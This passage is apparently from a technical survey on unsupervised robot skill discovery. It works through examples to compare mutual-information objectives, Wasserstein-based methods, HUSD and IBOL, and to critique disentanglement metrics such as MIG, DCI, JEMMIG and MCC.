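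|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 70, 20, 10 | 10, 70, 20 | 20, 10, 70 |
| Near-duplicates | 70, 20, 10 | 70, 10, 20 | 2.8, 48.6, 48.6 |

In the spread-out set, each skill has a probability of one third. In the other set, the two similar skills have a probability of 22.7% each and the third has 54.6%. With either set, the robot spends a third of its time in each state on average, and every skill is 0.43 bits from that average, so the mutual information is 0.43 bits. If the robot can achieve only these five distributions and their mixtures, 0.43 bits is the maximum, and the objective does not favor the spread-out set.

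A uniform prior doesn't prevent this and can even force some codes to be exact copies of others. In another example, Yang and colleagues place the centre of the circle at (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), with vertices at (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) and two more elsewhere on the circle. With four equally likely codes, reaching the maximum requires putting two codes at each of the first two vertices. The entropy of the code is then 2 bits, the highest possible, but the robot has only two skills.

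### Scoring the least distinct skill

Yang and colleagues propose a score called LSEPIN, for "least separability and informativeness", to use alongside mutual information. For each skill z, it asks how much the states reveal about a yes-or-no question: is the robot running skill z? Writing 1_z for the answer, the score of the whole set is that of its worst skill:

LSEPIN = min over z of I(S;1_z)

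The information for one skill has two terms, one for the skill itself and one for all the others pooled together:

I(S;1_z) = p(z) D_KL(p(S|z) ‖ p(S)) + (1 − p(z)) D_KL(p(S|not z) ‖ p(S))

In the spread-out set, this is ⅓ × 0.43 + ⅔ × 0.13 = 0.23 bits for each skill. In the other set, each of the two similar skills has only 0.227 × 0.43 + 0.773 × 0.04 = 0.13 bits. LSEPIN is therefore 0.23 for the first row of the table and 0.13 for the second, even though their mutual information is the same.

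The difference exposes a weakness in the score, which depends only on a skill's own probability and state distribution once the average p(S) is fixed. The near-duplicates score badly because they have to share the probability on their side of the triangle. A uniform prior fixes all the probabilities and so removes that penalty. In the example with two pairs of copies, each code scores 0.12 bits. A code at the same vertex would score the same if the other three codes all differed from it and from each other, as long as the average stayed the same. Yang and colleagues expect LSEPIN to favour four different vertices in that example, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

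The theoretical case for LSEPIN concerns learning new tasks. The worst-case adaptation cost is

max over tasks r of min over skills z of D_KL(p(S|z) ‖ p^r)

where p^r is the ideal state distribution for the task. It measures how far the nearest skill is from the ideal when the task is as awkward as possible. The argument works by looking at the farthest skill. Suppose the skills are 2 bits from the ideal on average and the farthest one is 4 bits away. If the farthest skill has a probability of 0.2, the others are (2 − 0.2 × 4)/0.8 = 1.5 bits away on average, so the nearest is at most 1.5 bits away. If its probability is 0.4, the limit falls to (2 − 0.4 × 4)/0.6 = 0.67 bits. Among sets that share this skill and maximise mutual information, a higher I(S;1_z) goes with a higher p(z), and so with a lower limit.

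That only lowers an upper bound, and the actual cost may not fall with it. Nobody can know in advance which skill matters most for the worst case, so Yang and colleagues treat all skills equally. They justify this for large state spaces and tasks whose ideal behaviour is far from the average. LSEPIN also leaves the vertices inside the circle undiscovered. A low adaptation cost means that a skill needs little retraining for a new task, not that a person can predict what the skill does.

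### Measuring distance between states

KL divergence does not depend on how far apart states are. Suppose one skill keeps the agent at one end of a nine-metre corridor and another keeps it one metre away. If the skills are equally likely, the mutual information between skill and state is 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if the second skill kept the agent at the opposite end. The Wasserstein distance between the two skills' state distributions would rise from 1 metre to 9 metres. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

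Yang and colleagues use a score called WSEP, which adds up the Wasserstein distances between all pairs of skills, counting each pair in both directions. Maximising WSEP also moves skills to vertices, but they no longer have to lie on one circle. In an environment where maximising mutual information finds three of five vertices, maximising WSEP can find all five.

Maximizing WSEP can also produce duplicate skills, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In the corridor, four skills that keep the robot at 0, 3, 6 and 9 metres have a WSEP of 60. If two keep it at one end and two at the other, WSEP rises to 72, although the robot now has only two distinct skills. Mutual information is higher for the four positions, at 2 bits, than for the two pairs, at 1 bit.

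Their algorithm PWSEP (projected WSEP) avoids this by learning skills one at a time. Each new skill maximises its Wasserstein distance from the nearest mixture of the earlier ones. This distance is zero for a copy of an earlier skill and for any behaviour the robot could get by mixing them. Once the robot has skills for the two ends of the corridor, the next skill would go to the middle, 4.5 metres from both. Yang and colleagues prove that PWSEP finds every vertex without duplicates if each step reaches its true maximum, which solves the vertex discovery problem in theory.

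Practice is less tidy. In a tree-shaped maze, PWSEP achieved the highest WSEP of the five methods they compared (31.6, against 15.3 for ordinary mutual information with an exploration bonus). But the last skill it learned moved away from the others instead of entering an unexplored branch, probably because training got stuck in a local optimum. A version that added LSEPIN to the ordinary method raised the LSEPIN score from 161.5 to 244.6, and its paths overlapped less. (These LSEPIN figures come from an estimator whose scale depends on the number of samples, so they are not bits.)

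There is little evidence that these scores predict performance on new tasks. On a simulated ant, Yang and colleagues report that task performance had a correlation of 0.95 with LSEPIN and 0.93 with WSEP. Those correlations come from only three agents, one of them untrained, and plain mutual information reached 0.92 on the same three.

Someone also has to choose the distance, and that choice, like the choice of input to a discriminator, determines which differences between skills count. Physical distance makes sense in a maze, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may require strong prior knowledge. For a walking robot, measuring how far the body travels would separate skills by destination, while measuring joint angles would separate them by posture.

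### Hilbert Unsupervised Skill Discovery

*Skill Disentanglement in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Dave and Rueckert, 2025) supplements mutual information with a different distance. Its method, Hilbert Unsupervised Skill Discovery (HUSD), compares real pairs of states and codes with shuffled pairs. If the code has no effect on behaviour, shuffling changes nothing, and the more the code controls the states, the more the real and shuffled pairs differ.

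HUSD measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. A kernel k assigns a similarity to any two pairs, from 1 for identical ones towards 0 for very different ones. With a and a′ standing for real pairs and b and b′ for shuffled ones,

MMD² = average k(a,a′) + average k(b,b′) − 2 × average k(a,b)

Suppose code 1 always leads to the left room and code 2 to the right, and the kernel is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. Two real pairs match half the time, two shuffled pairs match a quarter of the time, and a real pair matches a shuffled one a quarter of the time. MMD² is the sum of the first two rates minus twice the third, or 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25. If each code led to each room half the time, it would be 0. HUSD uses a kernel that falls off gradually with distance.

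During training, the method computes the reward like this:

1. Take a transition (a state and the one after it) from memory, together with the code that produced it.
2. Pair the same transition with a code drawn at random from memory, and estimate the MMD between the real and shuffled pairs.
3. Estimate how unusual the transition is from its distance to its nearest neighbours in memory.
4. Reward the policy with the novelty estimate plus λ times the MMD.

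The weight λ controls a trade-off between exploring and keeping skills apart. Dave and Rueckert trained ten skills in a two-dimensional maze and plotted 20 paths for each. With a small λ, the paths of different skills mixed. They began to separate at values from 10 to 1,000, and from 10,000 upwards they formed tight clusters that covered less of the maze. Two earlier methods that reward exploration, CIC and MOSS, covered the maze widely but mixed their skills. A third, BeCL, separated its skills but covered less. HUSD did reasonably well at both, though this judgement is based on the plots because the paper includes no score for separation.

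The larger experiment measured how well the skills prepare a robot for new tasks. Each method trained a simulated walker, a quadruped and a robot arm for two million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps to learn each of twelve tasks, with twelve runs per task. With the best and worst quarters of runs left out, HUSD averaged 79.6% of an expert's score, compared with 73.8% for CIC, 73.3% for APT (a pure exploration method) and 70.6% for BeCL. HUSD had the highest mean on eight of the twelve tasks, but on none of the walker tasks. (The paper's text gives nine, but its table shows eight.)

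CIC is the best comparison because it uses a similar exploration reward and representation but has no MMD term. HUSD beat it on eleven tasks, which suggests that keeping skills apart helps with later learning. But no one had to understand a code in this experiment, because the program tried different codes during the first 4,000 steps of each task and kept the one with the highest reward.

Distinct skills are not enough for good results on this benchmark either. DIAYN, whose whole objective is to make skills distinguishable, scored between 14 and 38 on the arm tasks, while HUSD scored between 151 and 166. Yang and colleagues consider the benchmark a poor fit for methods that only maximise mutual information. Those methods divide the states among the codes, whereas walking or flipping requires a particular sequence of states.

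Skills can also be far apart and still have little variety. Dave and Rueckert mention a quadruped that covers a lot of ground by rolling in different directions. An observer could identify each skill from where the robot ends up, but the robot would have learned only to roll.

### Readable but not disentangled, and the reverse

A code can be readable even when there is nothing to disentangle. For example, the code for the robot with eight headings in order has only one dimension and one factor.

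A code can even be readable when it fails the factor match. Suppose a tracked vehicle has two levers, one for each track, and each lever has a slow and a fast setting. The vehicle's speed is the average of the two settings, and the difference between them makes it turn. Each lever has an entropy of 1 bit but carries only half a bit about the speed, because the speed also depends on the other lever. Neither lever matches speed or turning. A driver can still learn the rule in a minute. (If the named factors were the speeds of the two tracks, the same levers would match perfectly.)

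For the opposite case, suppose one dimension selects among eight headings and another among eight speeds, both in random order. Each dimension carries 3 bits of information about the states, the two share no information, and each matches its factor exactly. The code meets all of Do and Tran's conditions, but speed setting 3 may be faster than setting 4 and slower than setting 2, and trying a few settings helps little in predicting the others.

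Disentanglement still saves this reader a lot of work, because the reader only has to learn eight headings and eight speeds instead of all 64 combinations. Identifying the two scrambled tables takes 30.6 bits, while identifying a single scrambled table of all 64 combinations would take 296. If the headings and speeds were also in order, 5 bits would be enough: 4 for the starting heading and direction of rotation, and 1 for whether the speeds rise or fall.

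## How latents are scored

A disentangled code can be much easier to interpret, so it would help to measure disentanglement. Some scores need only the codes and the states they lead to. Others also need a list of named factors, such as speed or heading, and a measurement of each factor in every run. Nearly all of these scores come from research on images, where an encoder computes the latent, and some behave differently when a program samples the code and a policy acts on it.

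A simple robot shows the differences. Its code has two dimensions, z₁ and z₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. z₁ sets how many metres east of its starting point the robot ends up, and z₂ sets how many metres north. Random noise with a variance of 0.01 (a typical error of 10 centimetres) affects each coordinate. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes one dimension move the robot north-east and the other north-west. Sending the robot due east then requires raising the first and lowering the second by the same amount, but the robot can still reach the same places equally often.

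For a normal signal with normal noise, mutual information is ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance). Here z₁ and z₂ each carry ½ log₂(101) = 3.33 bits about the robot's position, and together they carry 6.66 bits.

### Scores that need no labels

Do and Tran measure what each dimension adds once all the others are known:

I(x;z_i|z_≠i) = I(x;z) − I(x;z_≠i)

A dimension adds nothing if the policy ignores it or if it exactly copies another dimension. In the robot's code, each dimension adds 6.66 − 3.33 = 3.33 bits.

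A score for the whole code has to combine these values, but a plain average would unfairly penalize unused dimensions, even though a designer rarely knows in advance how many dimensions a model will need. Do and Tran compare a model with five useful and five unused dimensions to one with five useful and fifteen unused. If each useful dimension adds 2 bits, the averages are 1 bit and 0.5 bits, although the two codes are equally good.

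They offer two remedies. SEPIN@k (for "separability and informativeness") averages only the k dimensions that add the most. WSEPIN keeps all the dimensions but weights each by its own informativeness:

WSEPIN = Σ ρ_i I(x;z_i|z_≠i), where ρ_i = I(x;z_i) / Σ_j I(x;z_j)

An unused dimension has a weight of zero, so both models in the comparison have a WSEPIN of 2 bits and a SEPIN@5 of 2 bits.

The weighting has a cost. If the robot ignored z₂ and only ever moved east or west, WSEPIN would still be 3.33 bits, so a high value doesn't mean that the code controls much. SEPIN@1 has the same blind spot because it looks at a single dimension. (LSEPIN, the related score from the previous section, applies to whole skills.)

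The rotation changes neither score. Each rotated dimension still adds 3.33 bits about the position, but along a diagonal. If the robot ranges three times as far east and west as north and south, WSEPIN is even higher for the rotated code (4.48 bits) than for the original (4.27 bits).

The reason is visible when the quantity is split into three parts, as Do and Tran do:

I(x;z_i|z_≠i) = I(x;z_i) − I(z_i;z_≠i) + I(z_i;z_≠i|x)

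The middle term penalizes sharing information with other dimensions. It is always zero if a program draws the dimensions independently. The last term can't be negative, and it is positive when dimensions act in combination. So for most skill-conditioned policies, these scores measure informativeness plus a bonus for dimensions that act in combination.

The robot from the previous section, which turns left when two binary dimensions are equal and right when they differ, is an extreme case. Each dimension adds 1 bit once the other is known, so SEPIN@1 is 1 bit, the maximum, although neither dimension alone helps predict the turn. WSEPIN is undefined because its weights become 0/0. Do and Tran also define WINDIN, a variant that drops the last term. This removes the bonus, but for independently drawn dimensions it leaves only a weighted average of informativeness.

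### Scores that need named factors

To notice the rotation, a score has to know that east and north are the directions a person cares about. The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this one factor at a time. For each factor y_k, it finds the dimension with the most information about the factor and subtracts the information in the runner-up:

gap for y_k = I(z_i\*;y_k) − I(z_j°;y_k)

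Here z_i\* is the dimension most informative about the factor y_k, and z_j° is the second most informative. MIG divides each factor's gap by the factor's entropy, H(y_k), and averages the results over all factors. A gap near zero means that the two dimensions are about equally informative, or that no dimension carries any information about the factor.

In the original code, z₁ carries 3.33 bits about the eastward coordinate and z₂ carries none, so the gap before normalising is 3.33 bits. In the rotated code, each dimension accounts for half the variation in that coordinate and acts as noise for the other dimension, so each carries 0.49 bits and the gap falls to 0.

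Do and Tran's RMIG (robust MIG) keeps the subtraction but estimates the probabilities differently. The original MIG needs the distribution of images for each value of a factor, which is practical only for artificial datasets built from a known list of factors. RMIG instead uses the factor's value in each example, so it also works with real data and continuous factors. For a policy, this means running many codes and measuring, say, the speed each time. RMIG can also be divided by H(y_k), but Do and Tran warn that this favours unbalanced factors. For example, if falls are rare, the factor "the robot falls over" has low entropy, so dividing by it can make a small gap look large.

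MIG and RMIG share a weakness in that they don't measure whether the dimension most informative about one factor also encodes others. Suppose one dimension has 16 settings, one for each combination of four speeds and four body heights, and no other dimension affects either. The gap is 2 bits for each factor, the maximum possible, even though the same dimension sets both.

JEMMIG ("joint entropy minus mutual information gap") adds that check:

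JEMMIG(y_k) = H(z_i\*|y_k) + H(y_k|z_i\*) + I(z_j°;y_k)

A lower JEMMIG is better. The first term is the information the best dimension carries beyond the factor, the second is the remaining uncertainty about the factor, and the third is the runner-up dimension's information about the factor. Their sum is the joint entropy of the best dimension and the factor minus the gap, hence the name. For the dial with 16 settings, JEMMIG is 2 bits for each factor, because the setting also contains 2 bits about the other factor. For a dial with four settings, one for each speed, it is 0. If the dial has eight settings, two for each speed, JEMMIG is 1 bit, while the gap stays at its maximum of 2. JEMMIG also rises when the dimension has side effects that no one has listed as factors, but harmless extra precision in the dial raises it in the same way.

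Modularity, which Ridgeway and Mozer proposed in 2018, works from the dimension's side. It compares a dimension's strongest factor, y_k\*, with all the rest:

M_i = 1 − Σ_{k≠k\*} I(z_i;y_k)² / [(K − 1) × I(z_i;y_k\*)²]

K is the number of factors. With two factors, a dimension that carries 2 bits about speed and 1 bit about heading has a modularity of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. In the position code, modularity is 1 for each original dimension and 0 for each rotated dimension. But a dimension that carries only 0.01 bits about speed and nothing about heading also gets 1, and if the code contains two copies of that dimension, each copy gets 1.

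### Three scores from one set of predictors

Eastwood and Williams (also in 2018) split the question into disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, usually shortened to DCI. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each factor, train a model to predict it from all the latent dimensions.
2. Record how heavily each prediction relies on each dimension. This gives a table of importance values R_ik, with one row for each dimension and one column for each factor.
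3. For disentanglement, turn each row into shares that add up to 1 and calculate 1 minus their entropy, using logarithms to the base K so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Average over the dimensions, giving more weight to those with higher importance.
4. For completeness, do the same for each column, with the number of dimensions as the base.

Informativeness is how accurate the predictions are. Do and Tran use the word for information about the states, but here it means information about the named factors.

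Disentanglement is high when each dimension encodes only one factor, and completeness is high when each factor depends on only one dimension. The dial with 16 settings has perfect completeness but a disentanglement of 0 if speed and height depend on it equally. A heading stored as a sine and a cosine has high disentanglement but low completeness, because both dimensions encode only the heading but the heading depends on both.

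For the position code, the size of each regression weight can serve as the importance. The original code scores 1 for both disentanglement and completeness. In the rotated code, every weight has the same size, so both scores are 0. Informativeness doesn't change, because a linear model can still recover the eastward coordinate from the two diagonal dimensions with an R² of 0.99. With only the best single dimension, R² falls to 0.50.

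| Score | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| SEPIN@1 and WSEPIN | 3.33 bits | 3.33 bits |
| Unnormalised gap (RMIG) | 3.33 bits | 0 bits |
| Normalised JEMMIG, 100 bins (lower is better) | about 0.4 | about 0.9 |
| Modularity | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| DCI completeness | 1 | 0 |
| R², best single dimension | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| R², both dimensions | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A person could learn either code in about a minute. The zeros in the right-hand column mean that the dimensions don't line up with east and north, and they would become ones if the chosen factors were north-east and north-west. The eight shuffled headings described earlier are hard to learn, but they have a perfect gap of 3 bits. Among these measures, only those based on a simple predictor, such as the linear R² here or the score by Adel and colleagues, depend at all on how hard the rule is to learn.

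### Estimating the scores

The position example has exact answers because everything in it is normally distributed. With a real policy, mutual information has to be estimated from a finite number of runs. The usual method is to divide each continuous variable into bins, treat the bins as categories, and count how often each combination occurs.

The number of bins strongly affects both the mutual information estimate and MIG. With only two bins, split at zero, the original code appears to carry 0.80 bits about the eastward coordinate instead of 3.33. Eight bins can't give more than 3 bits, the entropy of eight equally likely categories. More bins bring the estimate closer to the true value, but they also raise the entropy that MIG divides by. With 20 equally full bins, the coordinate has an entropy of 4.32 bits, so the normalised gap of this perfectly aligned code is at most 3.33/4.32 = 0.77.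 The limit falls to 0.50 with 100 bins, while two bins, the crudest choice, give the highest value, 0.80.

Do and Tran tested this on dSprites, a set of artificial images with five known factors. RMIG was too low with few bins and levelled off above about 200. (The dSprites factors are already categories, so their entropy stays fixed.) JEMMIG kept rising, because its joint entropy grows whenever the bins get finer. Do and Tran suggest dividing it by H(y_k) + log₂(number of bins), which keeps it between 0 and 1, but even the perfectly aligned position code then gets about 0.4 rather than 0. In their tests, the number of bins did not change the ranking of the models. Comparisons made with the same bins are therefore safer than the scores themselves, and scores from papers that use different bins may not be comparable.

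Fine bins also need a lot of data. Twenty bins for the code and twenty for the behaviour make 400 combinations. With 1,000 runs, two unrelated quantities will appear to share roughly 0.3 bits by chance, compared with about 0.03 bits for 10,000 runs.

WSEPIN is harder to estimate than the gap because it involves all the dimensions at once, and binning is impractical in many dimensions. Do and Tran use random samples instead. With 15 or 20 dimensions, some of their estimates of I(x;z_i|z_≠i) were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, and they could not fully explain why. RMIG and JEMMIG avoid this problem because they are computed one dimension at a time.

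Choosing x is also difficult. The whole trajectory is the natural choice for a policy, but its hundreds of states, with dozens of numbers each, are far too many for these estimates. Kim and colleagues, who apply SEPIN@1 and WSEPIN to skills, use only the robot's location in the last state. They argue that once the last state is known, the earlier ones add little information about the code. The location is two coordinates for a simulated ant and one for a cheetah that runs along a line.

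Using the final position is reasonable for skills that carry a robot to different places, and it works well for the late turn described earlier. But if four codes make a cheetah run, roll, hop and crawl to the same spot, the final position gives 0 bits of information about the code, while the full trajectory gives 2. Scoring by final position also favours methods that learn to travel over those that learn varied postures.

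Kim and colleagues leave out the scores that need named factors. They say that without supervision, nothing leads training towards the factors a person has in mind, and that if the positions fill a circle evenly, any pair of perpendicular axes describes them equally well. This is a fair reason not to expect high scores on them, but the scores they do use would not detect the kind of rotation in the position example.

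### When the scores disagree

Image researchers found out early that these scores can contradict each other. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) required a score to be high for every code that has the property it is meant to measure and low for every code that lacks it, then looked for counterexamples.

DCI disentanglement can score a good code too low and a poor one too high. In one example, a code has eleven dimensions for eleven factors, and each dimension has 80% of its importance for its own factor and 2% for each of the other ten. Most people would call that a good code, but it scores only 0.6 because entropy heavily penalises many small importances spread over other factors. In the other example, one dimension captures its factor perfectly and a second captures hardly anything, yet the score is 0.957. This second objection is weaker,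 because checking informativeness as well would reveal the missing factor.

SAP, an older score that resembles MIG but uses linear predictions, also failed. When each dimension was the fifteenth power of its own factor, SAP was only 0.32, although every dimension matched one factor exactly. MIG met both requirements, but only for completeness, the property it measures. A code can be complete and still combine two factors in one dimension, as the dial with 16 settings shows.

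*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) examined the problem on a much larger scale, with more than 14,000 image models and eight datasets. In one comparison, two models looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one dimension at a time. The first scored twice as high as the second on MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) but lower on DCI disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94).

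Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since MIG penalises a factor spread over several dimensions and DCI disentanglement penalises a dimension that encodes several factors. The rest comes from how the scores are estimated. MIG, SAP, modularity and DCI all build a table relating dimensions to factors and then reduce it to one number. Locatello and colleagues recombined these two steps, for example by applying the DCI formula to a table of mutual information. When they changed only the table, the ranking of the models often changed. They recommend applying the DCI formula to both a table of mutual information and a table of importance values from decision trees.

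They also measured how much the choice of score matters. They used one score to choose a model's settings, then compared the result with a randomly chosen model trained from a different random seed. On the same dataset, the chosen settings did at least as well 82% of the time on the score used to choose them, but only 62% of the time on a different score.

Scores with and without labels can also disagree. When Do and Tran compared two families of image models, β-VAE and FactorVAE, a β-VAE had the highest WSEPIN and SEPIN@3, which don't use labels. But even the worst FactorVAE ranked above the best β-VAE on RMIG and JEMMIG, which do use labels, and on visual inspection of the images. Each of the β-VAE's dimensions carried plenty of separate information, but not about the labeled factors. Do and Tran conclude that a proper evaluation should use known factors.

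An average score can also hide large differences between factors. On dSprites, one FactorVAE had a normalised RMIG of about 0.72 for each position coordinate but 0.05 for rotation, and its average over the five factors was 0.49. For a skill-conditioned policy, separate scores for speed, heading and posture would be more useful than their mean.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of these metrics in *Who Guards the Guardians?* They built codes directly from known factors instead of training a model, so any wrong score had to come from the metric itself. They focused on DCI disentanglement, R² from a linear model and the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. In their review of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI.

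No score passed all four of their checks:

- **Correlated factors.** A score should depend on the code and not on whether the factors happen to vary together. With strongly correlated factors, MCC reached 0.97 for a code that mixed them all. DCI disentanglement erred in the other direction and fell close to zero for moderate mixing.
- **Missing factors.** MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the code contained only one of ten independent factors, because it scores only the pairs it can form.
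- **Extra dimensions.** For a code that mixed its factors linearly, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. The mixing had not gone away.
- **Random codes.** MCC gave 0.83 to pure noise when there were half as many dimensions as samples.

R² was reliable with correlated factors and random codes, so Joshi and colleagues recommend it when factors are correlated, as they often are for robots, which may be unable to take a tight curve at full speed. But R² computed from all the dimensions can't distinguish the original position code from the rotated one. It can show that the information is present, but another score is needed to measure how the dimensions divide it up.

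Factors that follow from others also complicate the missing-factor check. For example, distance travelled follows from speed and duration, so a code that sets those two loses nothing by leaving out distance. But none of the scores could detect this when the missing factor depended on two others jointly. The result for a robot therefore depends on whether someone included distance in the list of factors.

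Joshi and colleagues advise reporting the score of a random code next to every result, and distrusting MCC when the number of dimensions exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. Their tests did not cover categorical factors or encoders with random outputs, so they provide little evidence about a policy with 100 discrete skills.

Other recent work changes the scores. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) proposes "PCA MIG", which first estimates the directions in the latent space that correspond to the factors, then calculates the gap along those directions. If those estimates are right, the rotated position code would score 3.33 bits again. This is a sensible way to test whether a code contains separate factors, but a person turning the original dials would still move the robot diagonally. According to *Disentanglement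 Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a score for sequences with several factors must check that the intended factor changes and that the others stay the same, and the resulting measures can be hard to interpret.

Robotics researchers have begun to use the image scores as well. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on videos of robots and people to infer a "latent action", a code for what changed between two consecutive frames. Unlike a skill latent, it covers only a single step. The model divides its code into four groups of 32 numbers and uses several penalties to keep the groups distinct. On held-out robot recordings, it scored 0.86 for modularity, 0.68 for MIG and 0.88 for DCI, compared with 0.58, 0.37 and 0.60 for the best of five earlier models.

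The scores compare the code with the robot's recorded actions, so only the training is "label-free", although the paper also uses that term for the scores. The comparison with earlier models treats each of their codes as a single block. A block that contains everything about an action must encode several factors, so part of the gap in modularity comes from how the researchers divided the codes. Because the scores apply to whole groups, they don't show whether a person could interpret any of the 32 numbers in a group.

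## Bottleneck option learning: a method that claims more readable skills

Kim and colleagues make the most direct claim that disentangled codes are easier to read. Their method, Information Bottleneck Option Learning (IBOL), aims to separate the dimensions of a skill's code. They write that IBOL's skills have "a visually simpler and more predictable mapping with the skill latents" than those of earlier methods. IBOL first trains a low-level controller that makes the robot easier to steer, then learns the skills on top of it.

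### The linearizer

A robot with many joints has trouble learning to walk and learning distinct skills at the same time, so Kim and colleagues split the two problems. They first train a low-level policy, the linearizer, which receives a goal g instead of a latent code. The goal has one number between −1 and 1 for every number in the state (up to 47 in their experiments), giving the direction in which that number should change. Each goal stays in force for ten steps, and the reward at each of those steps is a tenth of the inner product of the goal and the change in the state:

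R = (1/10) (s_end − s_start) · g

Suppose the state consists of a robot's eastward position, northward position and body height, and the goal is (1, −0.5, 0). If the three numbers change by 2, −1 and 0.3 over ten steps, the reward is (2 + 0.5 + 0)/10 = 0.25 per step. Moving north by 1 instead of south would lower it to 0.15. The change in height has no effect because the goal's third number is zero. A reward based on the distance to a target state would need a sensible range for every number in the state, and it could not be made to ignore one of them like this. A simulated ant also reached more of the floor with the inner-product reward than with a distance-based one. Measuring the change over ten steps worked far better than measuring it over one.

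This reward does not set a target at which the agent should stop. Halving a goal halves every reward but leaves the best behaviour the same, so training pushes the linearizer to respond to the balance between a goal's parts but does little to make it respond to the goal's size. The goals have familiar names, such as "east", but changing their size is a poor way to control behaviour. IBOL therefore learns a separate code on top of them.

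### Learning the code

The second stage freezes the linearizer and trains three networks together:

1. The sampling policy chooses goals for the linearizer, which produces varied trajectories.
2. The trajectory encoder takes in all the states of a trajectory and returns a probability distribution over codes z.
3. The skill policy takes in the current state and z, and learns to choose the same goals as the sampling policy did.

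The encoder receives only the states, because an onlooker would not see the goals. After training, a person or program picks z, the skill policy turns z into goals, and the linearizer turns the goals into movements. A 200-step episode with the ant contains 20 goals.

The networks are trained to maximise

E_t[I(Z;G_t|S_t)] − β I(Z;S_0:T)

The first term is the information the code adds about the goal G_t once the current state S_t is known, averaged over the episode. The second is all the information the code holds about the trajectory S_0:T, weighted by β. This is an information bottleneck, meaning the code should keep only the information needed to reproduce the goals.

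For example, D'Kitty, one of the simulated four-legged robots in the experiments, walks on ground whose friction changes from episode to episode. Suppose the sampling policy picks one of four directions and the ground has one of eight friction levels, all equally likely. A whole trajectory reveals both, but a single state reveals neither. A code that records both holds 5 bits about the trajectory but only 2 bits about the goals, so the objective is 2 − 5β. A code that records only the direction gives 2 − 2β, which is higher for any positive β. A code that records nothing gives 0, which is higher still if β is greater than 1.

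Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so Kim and colleagues maximise a lower bound, the average of

log π_skill(g|s,z) − log π_sampling(g|s) − β D_KL(p(z|s_0:T) ‖ r(z))

The first term rewards the skill policy for imitating the goals, and the second rewards the sampling policy for varying them. The third keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed prior r(z), a standard normal distribution with independent dimensions.

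Because the sampling policy shares this objective, it also gets a higher reward for trajectories that are easy to encode. The behaviour and the code therefore adapt to each other in IBOL, whereas SeCTAR and EDL have to encode whatever their separate exploration produces. This mutual adaptation may improve readability as much as the bottleneck does.

A sampling policy that depends only on the current state is less flexible than the skill policy, which also depends on z. Kim and colleagues therefore give the sampling policy a random vector u, fixed for the episode, and add a reward when the encoder assigns a high probability to u. This resembles VALOR, which trains a network to recover the code from the trajectory. The addition makes IBOL partly latent-first, although Kim and colleagues class it as trajectory-first, and it makes it harder to tell which part of the method matters.

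### Total correlation

The argument that this objective disentangles the code rests on the last term of the bound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split such a term into three parts for image models, and Kim and colleagues apply the same split to trajectories. Let p(z) be the distribution of codes over all trajectories and p(z_i) the distribution of one dimension. Both can go into the ratio inside the KL term without changing it, because they cancel:

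p(z|s_0:T) / r(z) = [p(z|s_0:T) / p(z)] × [p(z) / ∏p(z_i)] × [∏p(z_i) / ∏r(z_i)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Averaging over trajectories and codes then gives

average KL term = I(S_0:T;Z) + D_KL(p(z) ‖ ∏p(z_i)) + Σ D_KL(p(z_i) ‖ r(z_i))

The last part has one term per dimension only because the prior r(z) is factorised, meaning it is a product of separate distributions r(z_i). The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero if the dimensions are independent. For two dimensions, it equals their mutual information.

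Suppose an encoder returns two numbers, each with independent noise of variance 0.01, and over all trajectories each number follows a standard normal distribution. The two numbers are either independent or have a correlation of 0.8:

| Part of the KL term, in bits | Independent | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the trajectory | 6.64 | 5.91 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.74 |
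| Mismatch of single dimensions with the prior | 0 | 0 |
| Whole term | 6.64 | 6.64 (before rounding) |

The penalty is the same for both codes, but the correlated one carries less information because its dimensions partly repeat each other. An encoder that must convey a given amount of information therefore incurs the smallest penalty when its dimensions are independent.

This is only a limited explanation of IBOL, because the exact objective penalises only the first part, I(S_0:T;Z). The other two parts appear when the fixed prior r(z) replaces the true distribution p(z), and together they equal the error of that approximation. DIAYN, VALOR and DADS also draw each dimension of z independently, so their total correlation is already zero. If IBOL's codes are easier to read than theirs, a lower total correlation can't be the reason. The noise in the encoder's output is a more likely reason.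 Because of this noise, the skill policy has to choose roughly the same goals for slightly different values of z, which favours a mapping that changes gradually.

The evidence from images is stronger. Chen and colleagues noted that earlier work had no strong evidence linking independent dimensions to disentanglement. They trained models with an extra penalty on total correlation alone and found that total correlation was closely related to the mutual information gap. Removing the penalty on the first part made no significant difference, though *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) calls that part's role controversial.

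IBOL gives all three parts the same weight, 0.01. The imitation term is an average over the 20 goals of an ant episode, so the equivalent weight would be 0.2 if the term were a sum. An ordinary variational autoencoder uses a weight of 1, and the β-VAE, which image researchers use for disentanglement, uses more than 1. IBOL's pressure towards independence is therefore fairly weak.

### Reading the coloured paths

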